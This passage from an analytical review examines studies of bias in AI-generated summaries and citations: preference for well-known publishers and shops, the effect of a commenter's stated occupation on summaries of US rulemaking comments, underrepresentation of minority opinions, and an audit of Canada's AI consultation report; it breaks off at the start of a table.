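This is clear evidence of source preference, but the question makes that preference likely. When two texts are equivalent, there is little to go on besides the outlet's reputation, which is real information about its journalistic standards.

Khan and colleagues ran a more informative test, using real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, they gave the models three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. The articles came from AllSides, a website that sets such coverage side by side. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in others. Showing the names substantially changed the models' choices. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, though the smaller models chose more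 evenly. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models chose it more often. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content may therefore be a preference for certain publishers.

The researchers also told the models not to favour any source. This had little effect, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem through instructions. However, the models were fairly small and are now old, and choosing one article from three is a simpler task than summarising eight.

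### When the worse item wins

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, run their own searches. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. The study did not cover news, so its results apply to news only by analogy.

Real search results differ in quality and position, so the study controlled for both. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing the item's source. The researchers then compared items from different sources that met the same requirements. They also rotated every list of results so that each item appeared once in each position. From these comparisons, they estimated how much more or less often a model selected a source's items than those of an average source.

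For the four most frequent sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source showed a statistically significant preference or aversion. The median preferred source was 15 percentage points above the average source, and the median avoided source was 18 points below it. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which sells similar goods.

The most striking result concerns pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a source that the model tended to avoid, the worse item won 68% of the time. With the sources the other way round, it won 2% of the time. Between two neutral sources the figure was 19%. (These are medians, and they count only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two.)

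Walmart's name may not explain that contrast, because its listings may be better in ways that the list of requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore hid the names and web addresses in the same lists and then restored them. Restoring them widened the gap between preferred and avoided sources by nearly 12 percentage points on average, and for most models the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. Next they swapped the sources of two items and left everything else unchanged. An item's selection rate was higher under a preferred source, by 19 to 65 points in shopping, 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 3 to 24 points for accommodation. Some of the smaller effects for accommodation could be due to chance.

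### Causes and remedies

Khan and colleagues found that how often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text does not explain which outlets models favour. Fox News appears near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, but models rank it low and the other two high.

Song and colleagues found more support for a different idea, that a model learns to use the source as a shortcut. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 examples, each showing a better and a worse product. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products met the user's requirements equally well. Models trained on an even split chose it about half the time. Nobody had told the models that the shop was good. Such training can therefore create a source preference,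 but the experiment doesn't show that it created the preferences in commercial models, whose training data are not public.

Training on balanced examples may be a remedy. In the same experiment, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs before this training and in 50% to 52% after it. For news, a developer would need examples in which the better article comes equally often from famous and obscure outlets, and someone would have to decide which article is better.

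Missing information is another cause. If a user asks for a low price and the listing gives none, the model may assume that a familiar shop is cheap. When the same suitable price was added to both listings, all five models tested chose the preferred source less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices had almost no effect. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap cut the preference by 7 to 23 percentage points, but this replaces one prejudice with another, and the statement may be false. Supplying the missing facts is more honest, but the models still chose the preferred source between 59% and 94% of the time.

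### Obscure sites get in too

Websites can appear in chatbots' answers without being well known. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which its analysts published in Politico in September 2026. They collected 168 answers about the elections from seven chatbots and looked for citations of 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. At least one of these sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

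The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, only the largest differences are informative. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, which may explain some of this gap.

NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about what chatbots cite, though that doesn't make its counts wrong. The prompts involved the 12 sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary question about the elections would bring one up. The analysts' article, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), also says voters are being served partisan talking points disguised as neutral summaries, but a count of citations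 can't establish that without a comparison of the wording.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT cited such websites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 responses about competitive races for the House of Representatives, roughly half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all of them about McCann.

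These findings are more consistent with the concentration results than they first appear. A model can prefer Reuters only if the search returns a Reuters article, and Reuters is unlikely to have written about affordability in one Michigan district. When few established outlets cover a subject, a site with 16 closely matching pages has an excellent chance of being cited. An outlet's fame probably matters most on widely reported subjects, while a close match with the question probably matters most on obscure ones.

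### When it is reasonable to prefer an established source

A publisher's name is useful when it indicates something the text can't show, such as whether anyone checked the article or whether the outlet corrects its mistakes. A model that ignored this on a medical question in order to treat sources equally would be open to the false-balance objection. Some of the preferences that Khan and colleagues found were sensible in this way. For example, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

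Current systems seem to favour reliable outlets overall, but this offers little or no advantage over ordinary search to the many people who read only the first few links. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sources in Google's AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of search results. The top three results scored 0.75, compared with 0.74 for the AI's sources on the same queries.

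Relying on a well-known name is much harder to justify when the relevant facts are on the page, as when a hotel plainly meets more of the user's requirements. It is even harder to justify when the purpose is to report opinions. A newspaper's record of accuracy is not evidence of whether residents oppose a road scheme, and a summary that leaves out a residents' newsletter because it is little known loses some of the views it was meant to collect.

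Fame is also only a rough guide to who is behind a publication, which is often what a reader needs to know. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet in Alaska, reported that partisan groups ran two new sites covering the Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. A system that trusted only well-known national publications would have missed that report, while one that accepted anything resembling a local paper would have cited those two sites as well.

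## How a speaker's occupation and writing affect the summary

People who write to a government agency often say who they are, and a model that favours some publishers may also favour some of them. Kim and colleagues tested this by swapping the names and jobs attached to the same comments, as other researchers had done with publishers' names on news stories.

### One comment, 32 writers

The researchers used 182 public comments from two US rulemakings, 102 on the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and 80 on the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants. They removed everything that revealed who wrote each comment, then added an opening sentence with a new name and occupation and signed the comment with that name.

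The experiment used 16 names, chosen to suggest men and women who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each name appeared once as a "financial analyst" and once as a "street vendor", which made 32 versions of every comment, plus one with no name or job. The two jobs differ greatly in prestige, but neither gives a person special knowledge of environmental rules. Using a doctor or a lawyer would have mixed the effects of status and expertise. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every version. Including extra runs to test spelling mistakes, other instructions and repeatability, they produced more than 106,000 summaries.

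Because the analyst and the street vendor were credited with exactly the same words, differences in what such people usually write can't explain a gap between their summaries. A model may phrase a summary differently on a second run, but this variation should not favour either job across thousands of summaries, so any consistent gap must come from the job label.

### The size of the effects

Only occupation made a consistent difference. The table shows how the street vendor's summaries differed from the financial analyst's.

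| Measure | Street vendor minus analyst | Average for all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment (embeddings) | −0.010 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | +0.028 | −0.25 |
| Reading level (US school grades) | −0.7 | 18.3 |
| Length (as a share of the comment) | −0.003 | 0.55 |

Kim and colleagues describe these differences as about 1% less similarity, a 3% shift in sentiment and language 0.7 of a grade simpler. The sentiment scale is two points wide, so that shift is only 1.4% of its range. The gap in similarity was in the same direction in all eight models, in both rulemakings and under two other instructions. The shift in sentiment disappeared under one of those instructions, and there may be no difference in length.

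Part of the effect may come from how it was measured. Both street vendor summaries printed in the paper mention the writer's job, which the original comment did not. Mentioning it makes a summary less similar to the comment, and "street vendor" is probably further in meaning from a comment on power plants than "financial analyst" is. Job titles also affect the reading-level score, because the standard formula adds 11.8 grades for each extra syllable per word and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". If a summary mentions the job once, this difference alone would account for the whole reported gap of 0.7 of a grade in a 50-word summary, and about a third of it in a 150-word summary. Deleting names and jobs from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of the effect is real.

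Gender had no detectable effect. Race had small effects on sentiment and length, but these did not persist under other instructions and depended on the particular names. For example, three of the four Asian names changed the summaries more than the average name did, but the fourth, Hung Nguyen, did not.

However, the experiment was much less able to detect effects of gender and race than of occupation. Every name appeared with both jobs, so differences between names cancelled out when the researchers compared the jobs. But each name suggests only one gender and one race, so the gender and race comparisons rest on just 16 names. Among the white names, the margin of error for the gap in similarity between women and men ran from 0.025 lower for women to 0.012 higher, which includes gaps larger than the one for occupation. Kim and colleagues also report strong statistical evidence that gender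 has no effect, but their calculation appears to count some 46,000 summaries as separate pieces of evidence. They found no gender effect, but one may still exist.

### What a small average can hide

An average loss of 0.010 in similarity can arise in very different ways. Suppose 10,000 street vendors comment on a rule. Every summary might lose 0.010, a slight change of wording that no official would notice. Or 145 of the summaries might lose 0.71, the largest drop that Kim and colleagues describe, while the other 9,855 lose nothing. The average would be the same, but the summaries would leave out almost everything those 145 people said.

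The published examples support the first possibility. In a case from the middle of the range, the model reworded a few phrases and softened others. In the case with the drop of 0.71, the comment was a page about a chemical safety review from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The model wrote that Mary Miller, a street vendor, had provided "no further substantive feedback", perhaps only because the page did not look like her own writing. The drop was also measured against a version with no name or job, not the financial analyst's version, so it can't show that her occupation caused the change.

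Small, consistent effects matter because they don't cancel out as random errors do. If a model slightly favours one kind of writer every time, adding more comments will not correct the balance. But the researchers had the models summarise one comment at a time, whereas an agency may combine thousands in one summary. A slight preference might then decide which of two similar comments the summary draws on, or it might disappear when the model merges them. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. The models were also fairly old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

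An agency could try removing names and jobs from the comments before the model summarises them. The researchers did this with software and two language models, but the results needed so much correction that they checked every comment by hand. Removing these details would also hide information that officials sometimes want, such as the fact that someone objecting to a limit on mercury has a job measuring it.

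### Good arguments and bad spelling

Kim and colleagues also had two language models rate how well each comment was written on a scale from 1 to 5, and people settled the larger disagreements. Each extra point was associated with a 0.094 rise in similarity, about nine times the gap between the two jobs. Better content, organisation, vocabulary and use of language all predicted more faithful summaries. Spelling and punctuation were much more weakly linked to similarity and were not linked to length or reading level.

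This is a correlation, and a vague comment may contain less for the model to preserve. The raters were also language models, which may rate highly the kind of writing that other models can easily summarise.

The spelling result has better support, because the researchers tested it by experiment. They added spelling and grammar mistakes to 94 of the weaker comments and compared the summaries with those of the unaltered versions. The mistakes had negligible effects. This should reassure people who make a few mistakes when typing in a hurry, but it is less reassuring for people still learning English. The researchers added only 2 to 2.5 mistakes per 100 words, while people writing in a second language make about seven on average, according to research they cite.

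Whether any of this is bias depends on what the model is responding to. Occupation is a fairly clear case of bias, since the words are identical and neither job is relevant, and nothing justifies a less accurate summary. If the rule were about street trading, the vendor's job would be relevant and the summary should mention it, but that would be a reason to take more care over the comment.

Whether the quality of someone's writing should affect a summary is a harder question than whether their occupation should. US agencies look for well-supported arguments, so a strong comment may reasonably get more space when a model summarises hundreds together. But weaker comments should be summarised just as accurately. If the one point in a rambling letter is that the writer's well has run dry, a one-line summary is fair if it reports the dry well, but not if it mentions only "concerns about water".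 The similarity score can't reliably distinguish between these two summaries.

The gap between the two jobs also seemed to be widest for the worst-written comments, so people with two disadvantages may lose the most. Kim and colleagues describe this as a possibility that needs another study. The measurement problem could also contribute. If badly written comments tend to be short, their summaries will be short too, and the words "street vendor" will make up a larger share of each summary.

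### A louder claim with less behind it

*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, makes much stronger claims. It describes a test that also attached different identities to identical federal comments, this time varying age, gender, education, politics and location. It reports that the summaries used gendered wording such as "She urges" only for women, weakened some criticisms, and changed their framing with the writer's politics. It concludes that models guess people's education from their writing style and favour professional language. The models scored below 0.5 on the paper's own index, where 1 means that demographic details make no difference.

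The two projects are so similar that the same group may have done both, but this is unconfirmed because the abstract lists no authors. If one group did both, they should not count as independent evidence.

Kim and colleagues' study has the stronger design. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, used comments that people had checked, and published the size and uncertainty of each effect. The other study's abstract describes a set of 10,000 comments but bases its results on "initial testing" of an unstated number. It doesn't explain how the index is calculated, so a score below 0.5 is hard to interpret. Its claim that citizens' voices get less than half of equal representation goes well beyond its examples.

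The findings on gender don't necessarily conflict. A summary can say "she urges" for a woman and "the commenter argues" for a man while preserving the same points, and this difference would barely affect Kim and colleagues' measures. The preference for professional language is plausible because vocabulary and organisation predicted similarity in their study. To establish it, researchers would have to write the same argument in professional and everyday language and compare the summaries. Adding spelling mistakes doesn't test this, and neither project isolated the effect of brevity or assertive wording.

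### How officials treat comments

It is fairer to compare the models with real officials, who may not be perfectly impartial. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined how the EPA changed its rules after public comment. They broke 29 proposals from 2010 to 2022 into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit, and used a language model to match comments to them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the obligations that drew more commenters may have belonged to rules that the agency was changing heavily anyway.

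The results for organisations and individuals are also ambiguous. Fan and Yao looked at heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had changed. Organisations were most of the commenters on 87% of the obligations with only editorial changes, but on 57% of those with changes of substance. These figures hardly suggest that organisations get the changes they want, but the first rests on only 15 obligations, and the pattern was again unclear within single rulemakings. The researchers also had to guess from the comments' titles which commenters were organisations. Their rule counted "on behalf of" as a sign of an individual, although companies use the phrase too.

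They conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because some people are better able than others to find the obligation that affects them and contest it in time. This is a reasonable reading, but it leaves open whether officials would treat a street vendor's comment differently from an analyst's. To find out, researchers would need to give officials the same comments labelled with each occupation, as Kim and colleagues did with models.

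A larger dataset shows why a person's job is a poor guide to the value of their comment. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used a language model to label the writers. About 30% of the comments showed specialist knowledge, compared with nearly 10% of those from individuals. But individuals are the most numerous commenters, so a summariser that gave less weight to people without impressive titles would miss a lot of expertise.

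A summary that favoured some groups would also miss the different concerns of others. In the same data, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' were about legal questions. Labour unions wrote most often about safety, while individuals wrote most often about the environment and health.

Exact wording can also matter, because an official who reads only a simplified summary can't borrow a commenter's precise definition. Spangher and colleagues estimate that agencies took language directly from 11% of the comments linked to rewritten provisions and 26% of those linked to new ones. People who checked a sample of these cases confirmed 80% of them, though similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

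Spangher and colleagues then asked models to write their own comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with government bodies 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. GPT-5 was more even, at 68% for industry and 61% for unions. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with the unions, though less than the models did. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising one, so these results are only indirect evidence about summaries, but they do suggest which arguments a model is likely to produce when its input doesn't call for different ones.

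### Testing for fairness before buying

US agencies usually reach these models through cloud services certified under FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks security and reliability but not whether a model treats people equally. Kim and colleagues propose adding a version of their experiment, in which the buyer has each model summarise identical comments attributed to different identities and compares the summaries. The NeurIPS abstract calls for a compulsory minimum score on its index.

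The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, has already called for requirements on bias and accuracy when government uses AI to summarise public comments. According to The New Republic, an executive order of July 2025 also bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". A model could pass a test of its politics and still summarise street vendors' comments less faithfully. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue that the public should have a say in the values of the models that governments buy, which would include deciding what such tests measure.

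A swapped-identity test is cheap and easy to repeat, and agencies should probably run one. But the published results are not yet a good basis for choosing a supplier. The gap in similarity was about 0.013 for Anthropic's models and 0.009 for Google's, a difference of 0.004 on a measure that may partly reflect the words "street vendor". One of the Google models gave the least repeatable scores of the eight. Kim and colleagues leave the pass mark for others to decide.

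A useful test would remove the identity labels from the summaries before scoring, have people check whether each main point was kept, and report the worst cases as well as the average. It would also use the agency's own instructions and its usual number of comments per summary, since these could change the result. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. Before Kim and colleagues finished collecting their data, Google withdrew one of the models they had planned to test.

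## Why rare opinions are represented less well than common ones

A summary can neglect a comment because of who wrote it, but also because few other people made the same point. Some of this neglect is unavoidable. In the street-closure example, five letters drawn at random would miss the 15% who opposed the plan about 44% of the time, which is 0.85⁵. The general formula is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of people who hold the view and *n* is the number of places in the summary. A view that 60% of people hold would be missing from only 1% of such summaries, while a view that 5% hold would be missing from 77%. With ten places instead of five, the figure for the opponents falls from 44% to 20%.

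Random draws often leave out a rare view, but they aren't biased against it. The opponents still get 15% of the space on average, because they get at least a fifth of any summary that includes them, which offsets the summaries that leave them out. A model amplifies the dominant views when it gives rare views less than their share over many summaries.

### A test with 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most direct evidence on how models treat rare opinions. The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all. Half the questions asked people to take a side, for example on accepting more refugees, and half were open-ended. Five models wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Six of the study's 4,500 raters scored each summary.

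The researchers used 80% of these ratings to train their judge, a small model that predicts them. They then had 18 models summarise the 3,000 opinions in sets of 10 to 300, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion in its set. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for overall quality ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each for two of the questions. One was whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and the other was how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they looked for statistical outliers by turning each opinion into an embedding and grouping the opinions, by stance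 for tariffs and by topic for AI. They then picked the 10% in each group that were farthest from their nearest neighbours.

Fewer than 10% of the people who met either definition met both. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people who wrote about tariffs met both, compared with about 12 expected by chance if the definitions were unrelated. The definitions measure different things. People judged whether they were in a minority without seeing anyone else's answer. One person who wrote that it was too early to know the effect of tariffs felt this view was unusual, though many others had said something similar. The outliers wrote unusual answers but often didn't know it. One person who liked tariffs because they restarted conversations about race didn't think their opinion was a minority one, and neither did another who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

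Both kinds of minority opinion got lower scores for representativeness than other opinions did.

| Question | Gap for self-described minorities | Average gap for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

These gaps are modest but larger than they look. The judge's scale also covers a second kind of rating, in which people compared two summaries, so the ratings from 1 to 5 take up only the middle half of it. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 is about 0.16. The largest gap is about as big as the difference in representativeness between the best and worst models.

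The researchers repeated the outlier analysis on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, so the better summarisers had nearly the same problem as the worse ones. Li and colleagues tested 13 models with their coverage measures and found that larger models were fairer in four families, but not consistently among the GPT and Llama 3.1 models. The result for self-described minorities still comes from two questions, and the newest models in the study are now more than a year old.

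### Are the gaps larger than chance would produce?

As a control, the researchers chose people at random, in the same proportion as the outliers, and compared their scores with everyone else's. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one does not create a gap by itself.

The study doesn't rule out ordinary loss, since even an unbiased random sample of opinions leaves out rare views more often than common ones. To measure amplification, the researchers would need to have the same judge score random sets of opinions in place of the models' summaries, much as Mahajan did with the Canadian consultation. Without that comparison, the study shows that people with minority opinions are less well represented, but not how much of the gap is due to the models.

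Both definitions also fail to pick out the people who took the less popular side. The researchers sorted the opinions on tariffs by stance before they looked for outliers, so an outlier may agree with the majority for an unusual reason. It seems reasonable for a short summary to leave out the kombucha, but not everyone who supports tariffs. A simpler test would compare the average scores of supporters and opponents, since the survey recorded each person's side.

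The judge is another weak point, because its scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. Random errors would not produce a consistent gap, but a systematic error could. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or odd opinions whatever the summary contains, all 18 models will appear to have the same fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For representativeness, the judge's correlation with people fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two questions that were not in its training data. Tariffs and AI were in that data, so the minority results are more reliable than the judge's scores on a new subject would be.

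The study also found that average quality rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. This may be right, but the average is a poor guide to how well summaries represent rare views. A view that 1% of people hold has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 opinions and a 95% chance of appearing among 300. The last 200 opinions mostly repeat earlier ones, and including one of the few rare views they add would hardly change the average score. Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence on length. They found that an early Claude model had more difficulty producing fair summaries of longer inputs.

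### Repetition as a sign of importance

Summarising programs have long used repetition as a measure of importance. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) traces the idea to work by Hans Peter Luhn in 1958, and notes that people also tend to reuse the source's frequent words when they write summaries. Some programs left out rare opinions on purpose. The program in *Learning Document-Level Semantic Properties from Free-Text Annotations* (2014) kept only the points that a plurality of reviewers made, to remove "rare and/or erroneous opinions". This is sensible for product reviews, where a single complaint about a battery may be a mistake, but much less so for a consultation, where a rare objection can still be valid.

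It was not obvious whether newer models would have the same tendency. *Modeling Endorsement for Multi-Document Abstractive Summarization* (2021) observed that neural summarisers didn't make full use of how often a point appeared, partly because developers had often trained them on single documents with little repetition.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how repetition affects language models' answers to contested yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. The study gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer, either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For one Gemini model, the rates were 75.6% for paraphrases and 63.7% for distinct documents. If the models weighed evidence sensibly, distinct documents should have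 changed their answers more often, because a paraphrase adds nothing new.

The effect was weaker when the model began with one document on each side. Repetition still influenced the answers, but the largest model then responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases. A consultation usually contains both sides, so it is closer to this condition. Answering yes or no is also simpler than writing a summary, which has room for several views.

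Repetition by different people is also informative. If 60 residents separately ask for a quieter street, a summary should give that more weight than one resident's request. This becomes a problem when a model can't distinguish 60 separate requests from 60 versions of one organisation's letter, like the 970 template responses in the water consultation. Naphade's results suggest that the 60 versions could have a large effect, at least when nothing else in the input contradicts them.

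### Training that favours likely text

Another proposed cause is that training rewards the most probable answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) gives a short proof of this. Suppose a model has to guess the view of one person who wrote about the street closure (60% in favour, 25% conditional, 15% opposed). If it guesses each view as often as people hold it, it will be right 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time, compared with 60% if it always guesses "in favour". The expected success rate is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of people who hold view *i* and *qᵢ* is how often the model guesses it. This sum cannot exceed the share of the most common view, so always guessing that view is the best strategy.

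In one study, GPT-4 and three Llama models answered survey questions as 395 types of American. On immigration, a model that reproduced the real spread of answers would have matched people's answers 45% of the time, and one that always gave each type's most common answer would have matched them 59% of the time. All four models matched them 55% of the time, so they gave common answers more often than people do.

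However, the proof doesn't fit the first stage of training very well. When a model learns to predict the next word, its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next. It minimises that penalty by matching the proportions in its training text, and giving a rare view zero probability would make the penalty infinite. The proof fits the later stages better, when developers tune the model to produce answers that people prefer.

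Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 runs. They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers publish every stage of its training. Its average total variation distance from the requested mixes rose at every stage, from 0.24 after basic training to 0.44 after the last stage of tuning. In another model family, a version with a lot of extra training on text other than instructions did no worse than the basic model. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for such a collapse, including that the people who rate answers prefer typical text.

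This may matter less for summaries than for simulated survey respondents, because writing a summary is more like describing a mix than sampling from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 mix in one answer, it did so correctly. On real survey questions, the distance from the public's answers was 0.46 when the model answered as a series of individuals and 0.22, still a substantial error, when it described the overall split.

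Some of the narrowing also occurs in predictions made without language models. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models' predictions of survey answers had 67% to 85% of the variance of the real answers, while those of a random forest, an older statistical method, had 72%. Removing the models' safety training had mixed effects, so different kinds of tuning may not all change the predictions in the same direction.

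### From a small lead to near-total dominance

If a model always chose the likeliest option, a group that featured in 55% of its training stories could feature in all the stories it wrote. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that something like this happens in stories about India. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four states, and compared the castes and religions in them with the census. With plain prompts, the "general" castes, which fall outside the official categories of disadvantaged groups, exceeded their share of the population by 34 to 54 percentage points in stories about births and by 23 to 57 points in stories about deaths. Hindus were overrepresented in every state, while Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were nearly absent.

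Asking for "another" or "a different" story changed the mix of castes but didn't reliably correct it. In Rajasthan and Odisha, the general castes sometimes fell below their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, they remained 43 percentage points above their share in stories about births. The prompts had even less effect on the mix of religions.

Seth and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-all", but they did not measure each group's share of the training data, so they can't show that a small lead became a large one. The general castes are only about a third of India's population. Their advantage comes from social standing, and perhaps from their presence in written English, whereas Hindus also have the advantage of numbers. One result contradicts this pattern. Marriages between the broad caste groups were much more common in the stories than in real life, possibly because the model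 chose the bride's and groom's castes independently.

Writing a story also differs from summarising because the model has only a prompt to work from, not a source text containing the minority's own words. The study is therefore evidence of how far a model's defaults can lean towards dominant groups when no such text constrains them. The lean in summaries is probably much smaller.

### Instructions to be brief and coherent

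A short summary must omit some views, as the random draws show, but its length may also affect which ones. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses shorter and shorter summaries to find out what models drop first, on the assumption that they drop the least important information. The same method could show at what length a rare opinion disappears, and whether it disappears sooner than it would by chance. Dash and colleagues found that a single extractive program could give groups very different shares of the summary at different lengths, so a longer summary isn't necessarily fairer.

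The effect of coherence is harder to assess. A model that has to write one flowing account could plausibly build it around the main argument and leave out points that don't fit, but none of these studies isolates this effect. The researchers who collected the 3,000 opinions asked every model for "an overall summary", which may itself encourage a focus on the majority. To test the effect of coherence, they would need to keep the opinions and the summary length the same, and ask for a single account in one condition and a list of separate views in the other.

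### Hesitant wording

The last proposed cause is that models overlook opinions expressed with less confidence, which would mainly affect people who think they are in the minority. Their responses in the deliberation study often contained phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers based this explanation on reading examples and did not test it. An experiment could give models the same opinion in a confident and a hesitant version, as Kim and colleagues gave them the same comment with two occupations.

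There is better evidence that models remove hesitation from the text they do include. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly lost conversational expressions of doubt and kept more of the formal ones. If the same is true of consultations, "I'm not sure this will work" may be more likely to disappear than "the evidence remains inconclusive".

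These were medical and scientific texts, and losing a hedge is different from losing an opinion. But sometimes a person's opinion is that they are unsure. One participant wrote that they were not sure whether tariffs would have a positive or negative effect and that more data was needed. A summary that counted this person as a mild supporter or opponent would leave out their view, even if it included their words.

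## What Canada's AI consultation summaries left out

Most of the evidence on rare opinions comes from experiments in which researchers chose the models and wrote the instructions. Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy let outsiders check summaries that a government actually published, because the government also released the responses.

### How the government wrote its report

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, ran the online consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025. The consultation asked 26 questions under eight headings, and 11,383 people submitted over 64,600 responses. About 83% of them answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation.

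According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a survey program picked out keywords, topics and sentiment in the responses. The department also built a system from four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the responses into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and required the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. They then wrote the report by paraphrasing or copying the system's summaries.

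The 90% target applies only to the sorting, not to the summaries, and a high average can hide a failure on one group. Critics of educational technology, for example, made up about 7% of the people who answered the education questions, so the system could have misfiled every one of them and still met the target. Outside experts suggested a way to improve the search for "meaningful minority opinions", but the report gives no figures on what that search found.

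The report also does not give the number of people who held each view. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist criticised the government for this kind of silence about the results. A keyword count in BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* suggested that Canadians were as concerned about AI's harms as they were excited about its economic benefits. Keywords are a rough guide, since a person who writes "jobs" may be hoping for them or afraid of losing them. The report does state, under "Overall Considerations", that people were divided between optimism and scepticism. It is harder to tell whether its summaries of particular subjects reflect that division.

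### Comparing the summaries with random responses

Mahajan audited two of the eight summaries, one on education and skills and the other on safe AI and public trust. Each is six sentences long. Mahajan combined each person's answers on a subject, up to three of them, into one text, and excluded responses that were in French, very short, duplicates or off-topic.

A person's coverage is their similarity to the closest of the six sentences, because one sentence can be enough to represent someone. If the similarity is 0.2 for five sentences and 0.6 for the sixth, the coverage is 0.6. The table compares the official summaries with the average of the 2,000 random draws.

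| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
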